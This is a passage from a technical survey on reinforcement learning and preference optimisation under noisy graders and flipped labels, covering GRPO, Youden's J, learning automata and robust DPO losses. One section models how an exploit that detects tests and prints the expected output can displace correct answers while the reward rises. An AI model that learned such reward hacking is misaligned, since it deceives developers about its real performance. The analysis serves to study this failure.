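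| J | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row except J = 0, which shows a small gain. A grader that failed 70% of correct programs still improved the model.

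At J = −0.1, accuracy fell much more than the equation predicts. At the starting accuracy, the equation has this run losing accuracy at about one fifteenth of the rate at which the clean run gains it, but the run lost 12.6 points while the clean run gained 8.0. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model writes longer answers, some of which exceed the length limit and automatically get zero, which would lower J further. Another possible reason is that a recurring mistake, such as a syntax error, can ruin the answers to every problem.

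### How much noise slows learning

Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate". As long as J is positive, they argue, noise delays the model but doesn't change where it ends up. The equation gives the size of the delay. Dividing the speed under a noisy grader by the speed under a perfect one, at the same p, leaves

J · √(p(1 − p)) / σ

The paper prints this ratio as proportional to 1/J, which would mean that noise speeds up learning. Noise actually slows learning, and the paper's text correctly describes J = 0.5 as requiring roughly twice as many steps.

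However, the factor of two doesn't always hold. With a grader that errs on 25% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones (J = 0.5), the model learns at half the normal speed when half its answers are wrong, about a third of normal speed when 10% are wrong, and about a ninth when 1% are wrong.

The type of error also matters. The next table compares two graders, both with J = 0.5, and shows how many times longer each stage of training takes than with a perfect grader.

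| Share of wrong answers falls from | Grader passes half of wrong answers | Grader fails half of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 50% to 10% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 10% to 1% | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 1.4 | 21 |

Late in training, a perfect grader passes almost every answer. The standard deviation of the rewards is then small, and dividing by it magnifies the few remaining failures. With false negatives, the grader keeps failing some right answers, so the standard deviation stays large and the remaining wrong answers lose this magnification. The long-run error then shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of steps, instead of 1/t². Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many steps, instead of about three times as many. False positives alone don't change the 1/t² rate.

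This also explains a puzzle in the experiment. Of the two runs with J = 0.3, the one with only false negatives did better, and Rad and colleagues say this supports their result about late decay. But under that result, the run with only false positives should have done better. The better explanation is that the model was far from the late stage. It began with about 87% of its answers wrong, and at that error rate the equation makes false positives more harmful than false negatives. If every problem were as hard as the average, the run with only false negatives would initially learn about 2.3 times as fast as the other. With groups of only eight answers, the expected advantage shrinks to about 1.25 times.

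So the slogan is correct about the equation's end point, but we can infer little from it about a run of fixed length. None of the noisy runs reached the clean run's accuracy, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether more steps would have been enough.

### From reward-inaction to policy gradients

GRPO descends from REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992). After each action, REINFORCE moves the learner's parameters in the direction that makes the action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. Suppose the learner stores one number zᵢ, called a logit, for each action, and that each probability is proportional to e^zᵢ. After a reward r of 0 or 1, the update is

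zᵢ → zᵢ + a·r·(1ᵢ − pᵢ)

where 1ᵢ is one for the chosen action and zero for the others. In the same notation, the reward-inaction rule is

pᵢ → pᵢ + a·r·(1ᵢ − pᵢ)

Both rules compute the same correction, but REINFORCE adds it to the logits and reward-inaction adds it to the probabilities. Williams noted that the two-action reward-inaction rule is a case of REINFORCE, with the probability as the parameter and a step size proportional to p₁p₂.

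This scaling turns the ordinary gradient into what is now called the natural gradient, which measures a step's size by how much the probabilities change. With two actions, the expected step of reward-inaction contains p₁p₂·J. The expected step of REINFORCE on the log-odds contains (p₁p₂)²·J, and GRPO divides this by σ.

The expected step of reward-inaction, a·pᵢ(M − cᵢ), where M is the average penalty, is what biologists call the replicator equation, in which a type spreads when it reproduces faster than the population as a whole. Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* that such a learner, if its steps are very small, follows the equation closely over any fixed period. Over unlimited time it may not, because chance can still leave a single run stuck on the worse action.

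Rad and colleagues show that GRPO follows a modified version of this equation, which behaves differently when several answers are right. The replicator equation preserves the relative shares of two answers with the same reward rate, but if the model uses one right method twice as often as another, GRPO gives its logit twice as large a push. In theory, the most common right method eventually displaces all the others.

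### Whether luck can lock in a wrong answer

The GRPO equation describes averages, but a real run uses small samples. Rad and colleagues compare the resulting fluctuations to genetic drift and put their size at about 1/√G for groups of G answers. When J = 0, only these fluctuations move the model, so separate runs drift in different directions.

When J > 0, the risk of lock-in depends on the update rule. A reward-inaction learner with a fixed step size may never try the right answer again. Under REINFORCE, the step shrinks as the probability of the right answer falls. Even if the wrong answer is rewarded every time, that probability falls only like 1/(2at), which sums to infinity over t, so the learner eventually tries the right answer again. A shrinking step size removed the trap in the last section for the same reason.

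Two papers by Mei and co-authors prove general versions of both results. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that natural-gradient learners, though faster on average than ordinary-gradient ones, can settle on a worse action with positive probability. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2023) proves that the ordinary gradient finds the best action with a small enough constant step size.

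GRPO has a further safeguard because the advantages within a group always add up to zero. If all eight answers in a group are the same wrong answer, and the grader passes some and fails others, the updates that raise and lower that answer's probability cancel exactly. The right answer therefore loses no probability while the model fails to sample it. When it appears beside wrong answers, it gains log-odds on average as long as J > 0. In the idealised case of two possible answers and endless training, GRPO therefore finds the right one with probability one.

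The assumption of endless training can be hard to meet in practice. If the model gives the right answer once in a million attempts, that answer first appears after about 125,000 groups of eight attempts on average. In the Python experiment, each problem came up only twice.

### Why an average J can mislead

The equation assumes that the grader is equally likely to pass any wrong answer. Real graders pass some kinds of wrong answers more often than others, and training changes how common each kind is.

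Suppose that the grader passes right answers 90% of the time and ordinary errors 10% of the time, but always passes a certain exploit, such as code that detects the tests and prints the expected output. The model starts out giving the right answer 30% of the time, an ordinary error 65% of the time and the exploit 5% of the time. The average false-positive rate is (0.65 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.0)/0.70, or about 0.16, so J is about 0.90 − 0.16 = 0.74, and the grader looks good.

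The next table follows the average path of a reward-inaction learner with a = 0.01.

| Trials | Right answer | Ordinary error | Exploit | J | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 65% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 61% | 27% | 12% | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 516 | 76% | 3% | 21% | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 1,800 | 50% | 0% | 50% | −0.10 | 0.95 |
| 4,700 | 5% | 0% | 95% | −0.10 | 0.995 |

Training removes the ordinary errors first, so almost all the remaining wrong answers are exploits. The average false-positive rate therefore rises, even though the grader never changes. The right answer's share peaks at 76%, exactly when J reaches zero, and then declines. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward won't see the decline.

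Under the automaton theory, this is a success because the learner found the action with the lowest penalty probability, which is all that ε-optimality guarantees. Guaranteeing correctness also requires the grader to pass the right answer more often than each wrong answer the model could give.

GRPO would take longer to reach the exploit. At the start, the push on the right answer's logit is about five times the push on the exploit's, because the model samples the right answer six times as often. The exploit therefore falls behind at first and catches up only after most of the ordinary errors are gone. A short training run could end before then and look safe.

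### Experiments with random and systematic errors

Small amounts of random error do limited damage. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO and added errors to a working grader. With no added errors, the model averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks. It averaged 47.8% when the grader failed 10% of right answers, and 46.8% when the grader passed 10% of wrong answers. J is the same in both cases, so false positives again did more harm than false negatives. Each score is an average of three runs, and the 0.6-point loss is not much larger than the usual difference between runs. Their proposed variant of GRPO, which favours variety among accepted answers, scored higher throughout but lost about as much to the added errors.

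In practice, a weak test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, so its errors are not random in this way. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied such errors with a preregistered experiment, meaning that the main hypotheses and analysis were fixed before the data existed. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks. One version of the training used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task.

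After 400 steps, the model trained on the weak tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower on tasks it had not seen, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely. Yet the weak tests had rewarded many wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and found that 48% were truly wrong. Most of the rest failed because of flaws in the larger tests or because of time limits. Sixteen answers per task from the untrained model predicted on which tasks the tests would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

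During training, the share of rewarded programs that were false positives stayed level in two of three model families and declined slightly in the third. Zhang then ran the last two families for 800 steps and again found no growth, although in one of them the test could easily have missed a slow rise.

The equation with an average J predicts that these programs will die out, since the tests still separate right from wrong overall. Counting each answer separately gives a better fit. A right program and a wrong one that passes the same tests both earn a reward of 1, so neither has an advantage. If the answers start at 30% right, 5% wrongly accepted and 65% rejected, a reward-inaction learner ends on average with about 86% right and 14% wrongly accepted. J starts at 0.93 and falls to zero as the rejected answers disappear.

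Zhang's result is reassuring about ties of this kind in small models over short runs. It is less reassuring about exploits that pass more often than honest answers, because Zhang found no sign of deliberate cheating in the rewarded programs. Zhang also cites controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which systematic false positives caused anything from a plateau to a collapse. The outcome depended more on which wrong answers the grader accepted than on how many it accepted.

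False negatives can be systematic too. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) generated 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems and measured how often a grader's errors occurred together. The correlation within a group was 0.53. By a standard formula from survey research, eight answers with that correlation carry as much information about the grader's errors as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones. Errors clustered strongly when the answers contained square roots, intervals or symbolic expressions, and hardly at all for units. Some of the clustering may reflect the difficulty of the problems, which Xin did not separate out. Xin also did not train a model on these rewards.

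Clustered errors can change the end point of training as well as its speed. For example, a grader might fail every answer written as a fraction, on a set of problems where half the right answers are fractions. It passes half of all right answers and no wrong ones, so J averages 0.5. The model would slowly learn all the problems if errors at these rates were random, but this grader's J is 1 on half the problems and 0 on the rest. All eight answers to a fraction problem fail, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem unless it happens to write a decimal.

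### Traits other than correctness

J describes what happens to one trait of an answer, correctness, but the same reasoning works for any trait. Under the replicator equation, a trait spreads at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward, which is positive when answers with the trait receive more reward than average. Biologists call this general form the Price equation. For correctness, the covariance is p(1 − p)·J.

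A trait can therefore spread even if it isn't itself rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with GRPO in a small artificial model, where the reward depended only on a hidden quality. A trait that tended to accompany high quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany low quality became rarer. A confident tone could spread in the same way if a grader's mistakes favour confident answers.

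Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and co-authors, develops this idea into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures how much different training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers report that it held up across several training pipelines. A developer with a faulty grader should therefore measure an exploit's covariance with the reward, which in the example above is positive from the first step, while the average J of 0.74 gives no information about the exploit.

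Simple selection equations can also predict the course of real training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assumes that a behaviour gains weight in proportion to its average advantage, and that the reward therefore grows in proportion to its spread within a group. After fitting one constant on a single run, the report predicts the gains in reward across 318 runs, and its predictions correlate with the actual gains at 0.79. This is evidence that the equations predict reward, but a model can gain reward by fooling the grader.

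### What the automaton leaves out

The GRPO equation describes many updates on a single prompt, but a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. The Python experiment made only two passes through the problems, so most of the improvement must have come from what the model learned on other problems. Sharing weights can protect a model from a bad grader, since good feedback on most prompts may teach skills that also help where the feedback is poor. But bad feedback on some prompts can also make the model worse on others. Zhang's data don't show which effect is stronger. On unseen tasks with weak original tests, the model trained on weak tests scored 1.6 points lower than its counterpart in one model family and 1.4 points higher in another.

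Sharing also favours habits that earn reward on many prompts. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes a model more likely to learn to reason about the reward itself. An equation for a single prompt cannot represent this strategy, because its advantage comes from working across many prompts.

Many developers also add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, known as a KL penalty. Rad and colleagues add it to their equation as a pull toward the reference model's share of wrong answers, p_ref:

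dp/dt = −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)² − βp(1 − p)[log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p_ref/(1 − p_ref))]

Here β is the strength of the penalty. The model now settles where the penalty balances the push from the grader, which leaves some answers wrong even with a perfect grader. The penalty limits the damage when J is negative, but it also lets noise change the end point. With p_ref = 0.5 and β = η/10, a perfect grader leaves about 7% of answers wrong, while a grader that errs 25% of the time in each direction leaves about 18% wrong, however long training lasts. "Rate, not fate" therefore fails here, even with purely random errors and a positive J. Rad and colleagues, Zhang, and Fu and colleagues all left the penalty out of their experiments, so none of them tested this prediction.

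## Raters whose preference labels are sometimes reversed

An automatic grader judges one answer at a time, but human raters usually compare two answers and label one as better. Their typical error is to reverse the label, marking the worse answer as better. Suppose a rater reverses labels at random with probability q, the flip rate. The probability of a correct label minus the probability of a reversed one is then 1 − 2q, which is Youden's index for such a rater. It determines how misleading the labels are and how much data is needed to compensate.

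### How often raters disagree

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton used expert labels on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. They estimated that humans match the expert label 77% of the time, while the best language model did so 60% of the time. Agreement was no higher in early work on training models on preferences. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers for a dataset of conversations that the company published the same year.

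Error rates can be estimated from how often raters agree. If two raters each reverse labels independently with probability q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 1 − 2q(1 − q). Agreement of 73% then implies that q is about 16%, and agreement of 63% implies about 25%. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites later estimates that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noise. The 77% agreement with experts in *TASTE* implies an error rate of 23% if the experts are always right, but only 13% if they err as often as the other raters.

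Asking raters to label the same pairs twice helps explain why they disagree. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of pairs, but each repeats their own earlier label on 90%. If random errors were the only cause, the two raters would also agree on 90%, so most of their disagreement must come from lasting differences of opinion.

Raters agree less often, both with themselves and with each other, when the answers are close in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who labels a pair twice gives the same label 91% of the time if the gap between the answers' hidden scores is three, 61% if it is one, and 50% if it is zero. Two raters who share the same hidden scores agree at these rates too. Low agreement on hard questions is therefore normal even if nobody makes a careless mistake.

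### Slips and near-ties

A rater can reverse a label through a slip, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button, which can happen on any pair. A label can also be reversed because the two answers are nearly tied. Im and Li model a slip as a reversal with a fixed probability, and a near-tie as a random choice whose odds depend on the gap between the two answers' scores.

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for near-ties, so if raters split 60 to 40 over two answers, the split is accurate evidence of a small gap. But a label reversed by mistake misrepresents the rater's preference. Such mistakes distort estimates of the largest gaps most, because the model assigns almost no probability to reversals there.

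One label is not enough to tell a slip from a near-tie. Suppose raters slip on 10% of pairs. If the gap between the two answers' true scores is one, a label that contradicts those scores has only a 23% chance of being a slip. If the gap is three, the chance is 69%. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that when each label has a 50% chance of reversal, no method can reliably find all the reversed labels among n pairs with one label each, even given every true gap, unless the gaps are of order log n. For 20,000 pairs, log n is about 9.9. At that gap, a rater who makes no slips would prefer the worse answer about once in 20,000 labels, and few real pairs have gaps that large.

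### A constant flip rate shrinks the measured gap

Let p be the chance that a rater who makes no slips prefers answer A to answer B. With flip rate q, the share of labels that favour A becomes

(1 − q)p + q(1 − p) = q + (1 − 2q)p

The two answers keep their order as long as the probability q of a reversed label is below one half, as with the mislabelled examples in Rajaraman and Sastry's concept learning. But a Bradley-Terry fit converts the share of labels preferring one answer into a gap between the two scores, and the reversals shrink this gap.

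| True gap | Measured gap, 10% flips | Measured gap, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 0.84 |

Small gaps shrink to about 1 − 2q times their true size. Large gaps shrink much more, because with 10% flips no answer can be preferred in more than 90% of its labels, so no measured gap can exceed log 9, or about 2.2.

For DPO, the effect of flipped labels depends on β, the strength of the pull toward the reference model. Suppose there are only two answers, the reference model gives each 50% of the time, and the true gap is three. With β = 1, the trained model gives the better answer 95% of the time without flips, 86% with 10% flips and 68% with 30%. The better answer wins the same shares of the labels, so the model matches probabilities as the human subjects of the 1950s did. With β = 0.1, the model gives the better answer more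 than 99.9% of the time even with 30% flips, but it is also ten times as sensitive to chance errors in the measured gap as with β = 1.

The uneven shrinkage can also change the order of answers that raters never compare directly. Suppose answer A is 4 above C, B is 1.9 above D, and D is 1.9 above C. B is then 3.8 above C, slightly below A. With 10% of labels flipped, the fit puts A only 2.05 above C. The two smaller gaps shrink to 1.36 each, which puts B 2.72 above C and therefore above A. This cannot happen if raters compare all pairs equally often, because A then still wins more labels in total than B.

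### A loss that corrects for the flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, undo the shrinkage by changing the loss. Let L(w, l) be the ordinary DPO loss when w is the answer labelled better and l is the other one. Their corrected loss is

[(1 − q)·L(w, l) − q·L(l, w)] / (1 − 2q)

The subtracted term removes, on average, what the reversed labels contribute. Consider again a model that gives an 80% chance to the right preference. Its loss is 0.22 if the label is right and 1.61 if the label is reversed. With q = 0.2, the corrected loss is

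- right label: (0.8 × 0.22 − 0.2 × 1.61)/0.6 = −0.24
- reversed label: (0.8 × 1.61 − 0.2 × 0.22)/0.6 = 2.07

The right label occurs 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.24) + 0.2 × 2.07 = 0.22, the same as the loss on a clean label. Without the correction, the average would be 0.50. The corrected average equals the clean loss for any pair and any q below one half, because the terms in L(l, w) cancel and the rest add up to (1 − 2q)·L(w, l).

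The correction increases the variance of the loss. The two possible values of the corrected loss differ by h/(1 − 2q), where h is the gap that the model currently assigns to the pair, so the variance is q(1 − q)h²/(1 − 2q)². In the example, h is log 4, or 1.39. In the theory of Chowdhury and colleagues, reversed labels multiply the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy by 1/(1 − 2q)², which is listed in the last column below.

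| Flip rate q | Standard deviation of the corrected loss | Data needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.52 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.92 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 1.6 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 3.4 | 25 times |
| 45% | 6.9 | 100 times |
| 49% | 35 | 2,500 times |

The underlying theorem says that the error in the model's parameters is at most of order

1/(1 − 2q) · √(d/n)

for d parameters and n labelled pairs. It assumes that the flip rate is known and the same for every pair, and that preferences otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model. To turn small parameter errors into near-optimal reward, Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that the log-probabilities of answers depend linearly on the parameters, as when training adjusts only a model's last layer, and that the reference model's answers vary in every direction that matters. For a full neural network, their bound contains a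 term that does not vanish however much data there is.

The bound also limits the size of the parameters. This matters because the correction makes the loss right only on average over many possible labels, and a dataset usually has just one label per pair. For that one label, the corrected loss falls without limit as the model widens the gap in the label's favour. A large model that can memorise individual pairs could therefore lower its loss indefinitely by becoming more and more certain of every label, including the reversed ones.

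An older method, label smoothing, avoids this. Mitchell's 2023 version for DPO adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it: (1 − q)·L(w, l) + q·L(l, w). The gap for a single label then stops growing at log((1 − q)/q), which is 2.2 for q = 0.1. But on average, smoothing has the same effect as flipping the labels a second time. With 10% flips, a true gap of 3 shrinks to 1.83, and smoothing reduces it further to 1.32.

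### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Chowdhury and colleagues prove nothing about a wrong value of q and suggest choosing it by testing several values on held-out data. What happens on average follows from the formula. If the share of labels for the better answer is s and the developer assumes a flip rate g, training aims for a preference probability of

(s − g)/(1 − 2g)

If the guessed flip rate g is below one half, the target probability is above one half whenever s is, so a wrong guess doesn't reverse the order of two answers that raters compare directly. But it does change the gap between them. With a true gap of three and 10% flips, s is 86.2%. A guess of 5% gives a gap of 2.2, which is still better than the uncorrected 1.83. A guess above 13.8% gives a target probability above one, so the loss has no minimum and the gap grows without limit. For the clearest pairs, even a slight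 overestimate can cause this.

The available evidence also supports guessing a low flip rate. On Anthropic's dataset, Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and 10% worked best, although later estimates of the noise in that dataset exceed 25%. Some of that noise may be near-ties, which need no correction. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with no flipped labels, plain DPO had a relative error of 0.16, compared with 0.45 for the corrected loss.

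### Flips that depend on the pair

Raters probably reverse labels more often on some pairs than on others, for example when both answers are long. If every pair's flip rate is below one half, the majority label on each pair is still right. But a language model doesn't learn each pair separately, so if the flips follow a pattern, it can learn that pattern.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that works without an estimate of the flip rate. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K for every gap z. One example is 1/(1 + e^z), with K = 1. With flip rate q, the average loss is

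(1 − q)·ℓ(z) + q·ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2q)·ℓ(z) + qK

With a symmetric loss, noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the same scores minimise it with or without flips. The ordinary DPO loss is not symmetric. When the model's scores strongly contradict a label, the penalty grows almost in proportion to the gap between the scores, so a few reversed labels on clear pairs can outweigh many correct ones.

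Their theorem allows labels to be flipped at one rate when the first answer is better and at another when the second is, provided both rates are below one half. It assumes that the majority preference always agrees with the true scores, that any two answers can appear together in the data, that some answers are better than others, and that the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability. The learned scores then rank the answers correctly, and a model trained on them earns a higher average true reward than the reference model, which is a weak standard similar to expediency. Symmetric losses also discard information about the size of the gaps between scores. The example loss is lowest at an infinite gap whenever one answer wins a majority, so training widens the gap without limit whether the preference is 51% or 95%.

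The two flip rates can describe a rater who favours whichever answer comes first. Such a rater might never err when the first answer is better, but err half the time when the second is. If the first answer is better in 80% of pairs, the overall flip rate is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Nishimori and colleagues show that shuffling the order of the answers turns this into ordinary random noise at 10%. They also mention a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model. The theorem doesn't cover this rater, because the flip rate is 100% whenever the older model's answer is better.

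Even a milder bias of this kind can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a careful rater would prefer model X's answer 30% of the time and model Y's 70% of the time. A biased rater never reverses a preference for X but reverses 40% of preferences for Y. Then 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58% of the labels favour X, the worse model, although both flip rates are below one half. Shuffling the answers doesn't help, because the errors depend on which model wrote the answer, not its position.

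Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. Their flip model predicts this rate from the lengths of the two answers, from how probable the language model finds them, and from the model's current scores. If ε is the estimated rate and p is the chance the model gives to the observed label, the loss is

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

The loss of Xu and colleagues treats a surprising label very differently from the corrected loss. With a flip rate of 20%, plain DPO gives a weight of 0.95 to a label that the model gives a 95% chance of being wrong. The corrected loss raises this weight to 1.28 and balances the increase by adding the same amount to the weight of correct labels. The loss of Xu and colleagues lowers it to 0.12. Under their loss, the pair has no effect at an estimated flip rate of 50%, and above 50%, training pushes the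 model toward the answer that the rater rejected.

The guarantee for this method requires an accurate flip model, and preference labels alone may not be enough to learn one. Suppose raters label the shorter answer as better in 70% of pairs that differ a lot in length. The flip model can treat most of these labels as errors, or the language model can learn that people like short answers. Both explanations fit the labels, so a developer needs some trusted labels on such pairs to decide between them.

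Im and Li ask instead how well models generalise to new prompts if developers ignore the noise and use ordinary preference losses. In their setting, the prompts form two clusters in the model's internal representation. One fixed short reply is right for one cluster and another for the other, and training stops while the loss is still near its starting value. They prove that the share of new prompts on which the model prefers the wrong reply stays close to zero as long as the flip rate is below one half by a margin of order

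((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

where N is the number of labelled samples and γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. The square root is about 0.08 for 1,000 samples and 0.01 for 100,000, so more data brings the tolerable flip rate closer to one half. The factor in front is 2 for γ = 2 but 21 for γ = 0.1, so loosely grouped prompts need far more data. The theorem also covers near-ties, with a flip rate calculated from the gaps. It applies to two fixed replies and says little about comparing long, varied answers.

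### Experiments with randomly flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, an early language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used 10,000 pairs, kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, and flipped 40% of the labels. Training on clean labels led to a final score of 0.99. With the flipped labels, plain DPO scored 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and the corrected loss 0.99. The same correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94 when they trained a separate reward model. Full recovery at a 40% flip rate is impressive, but the task rewards only one simple trait, so 10,000 pairs may be plenty even after a 25-fold loss of efficiency.

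Luo and colleagues tested a broader task. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 general comparisons, and a separate reward model judged its answers on 2,000 prompts. The table shows how often its answers beat those of a model trained with plain DPO on unflipped labels, averaged over three runs. The corrected loss and label smoothing both used the true flip rate.

| Flipped labels | Plain DPO | Corrected loss | Label smoothing | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
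|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 43.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 36.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 29.9% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

The corrected loss undid most of the damage when 10% of labels were flipped, but only about a third of it when 30% were flipped, a rate at which the theory requires more than six times as much data. Label smoothing did worse than no correction, as expected if it shrinks the gaps a second time.

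RW-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, gives each label a reliability score and lowers it when the model strongly contradicts the label. PLC-DPO, a slightly earlier method, mixes each label with its reverse according to the model's current gap. Both held up well at every flip rate, but probably not because they found the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO did equally well, even though its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. Both methods also beat plain DPO on data with no added flips, so part of their advantage may come from noise already in the data or something unrelated to noise. Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO finds the clear flips in a simple linear model, but the theorem doesn't cover the settings they used for the language model.

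In their simulations, correcting the loss for the overall flip rate helped the learner recover the size of the gaps, but not which features people care about. With random flips, the correction cut the relative error in the learned preferences from 0.63 to 0.41, but the angle between the learned and true directions of preference was 0.38 with or without it. When flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the angle rose to 0.59, again with or without the correction.

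### Experiments with patterned flips and near-ties

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two versions of Anthropic's dataset. In one they flipped labels at random, and in the other they flipped labels to favour shorter answers. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the model ranked correctly. Dr. DPO is a method designed to withstand noise, and GAPO is the method they propose.

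| Flipped labels | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

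Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered plain DPO's score by one percentage point, while flipping 10% by length lowered it by almost twelve. Dr. DPO performed well with random flips but fell below chance with patterned ones. The plain DPO scores don't fall steadily, so differences of two or three points may be noise, but the gap between random and length-based flips is much larger. An average flip rate, like an average J, can hide such a pattern. If 10% of all labels are wrong and all the errors fall on one fifth of the pairs, half the labels in that fifth are wrong.

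GAPO reduces the influence of pairs whose ranking is fragile, meaning that a small harmful change to the model's weights would sharply narrow the gap between the two answers. After one pass through data with 20% of labels flipped at random, 30% of the labels were wrong in the fifth of pairs whose influence GAPO reduced most, compared with 17% in the fifth it reduced least. Flipped pairs were therefore more likely to lose influence, but most of the pairs in the most reduced fifth had correct labels. On a 7-billion-parameter model, 20% flips lowered GAPO's win rate on a standard test from 35.7% to 27.8%. SimPO, a similar method without this safeguard, scored lower both with and without flips but dropped slightly less, from 32.1% to 25.1%.

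Reversed labels appear to do less harm when the two answers are nearly tied. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true scores and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. To create noise, they drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. Most of these reversals fall on close pairs, since the chance of a reversal is 38% when the true scores differ by 0.5 but only 5% when they differ by three. They then used each small reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers and measured the true score of its choice.

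With or without noise, the highest true score rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it. These percentages measure how well the curve's shape fits, not its height, so they don't show how much the noise lowered the reward. Growth this slow limits the effect of losing data. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), losing nine tenths of 300,000 comparisons would lower it by only about 10%. The theory behind the curve assumes that each label's error is independent of the others and depends only on the gap in scores, so it doesn't cover errors caused by a shared preference for short answers.

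## Several teachers who disagree

Raters can disagree without any of them making a mistake, because people want different things from an answer. Learning automata theory models this with several teachers who each reply to every action. Narendra and Koditschek (1977) introduced the model in *Fixed Structure Automata in a Multi-Teacher Environment* and asked what changes when a new teacher joins an existing group. Their learner has a fixed set of internal states. They examined how the choice of switching strategy, the rule for when the replies make the learner change state, affects its expediency and speed of convergence.

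A learner with only two states, one for each action, shows how these two aims can conflict. It repeats its action until a penalty makes it switch. With one teacher and c = (0.2, 0.4), it chooses the better action two thirds of the time in the long run, and its distance from that share shrinks by 60% per trial. If there is a second, independent teacher with the same penalty probabilities and the learner switches only when both penalise it, the long-run share rises to 80%, but the distance shrinks by only 20% per trial. If it switches when either teacher penalises it, it reaches its long-run share after one trial, but that share is only 64%.

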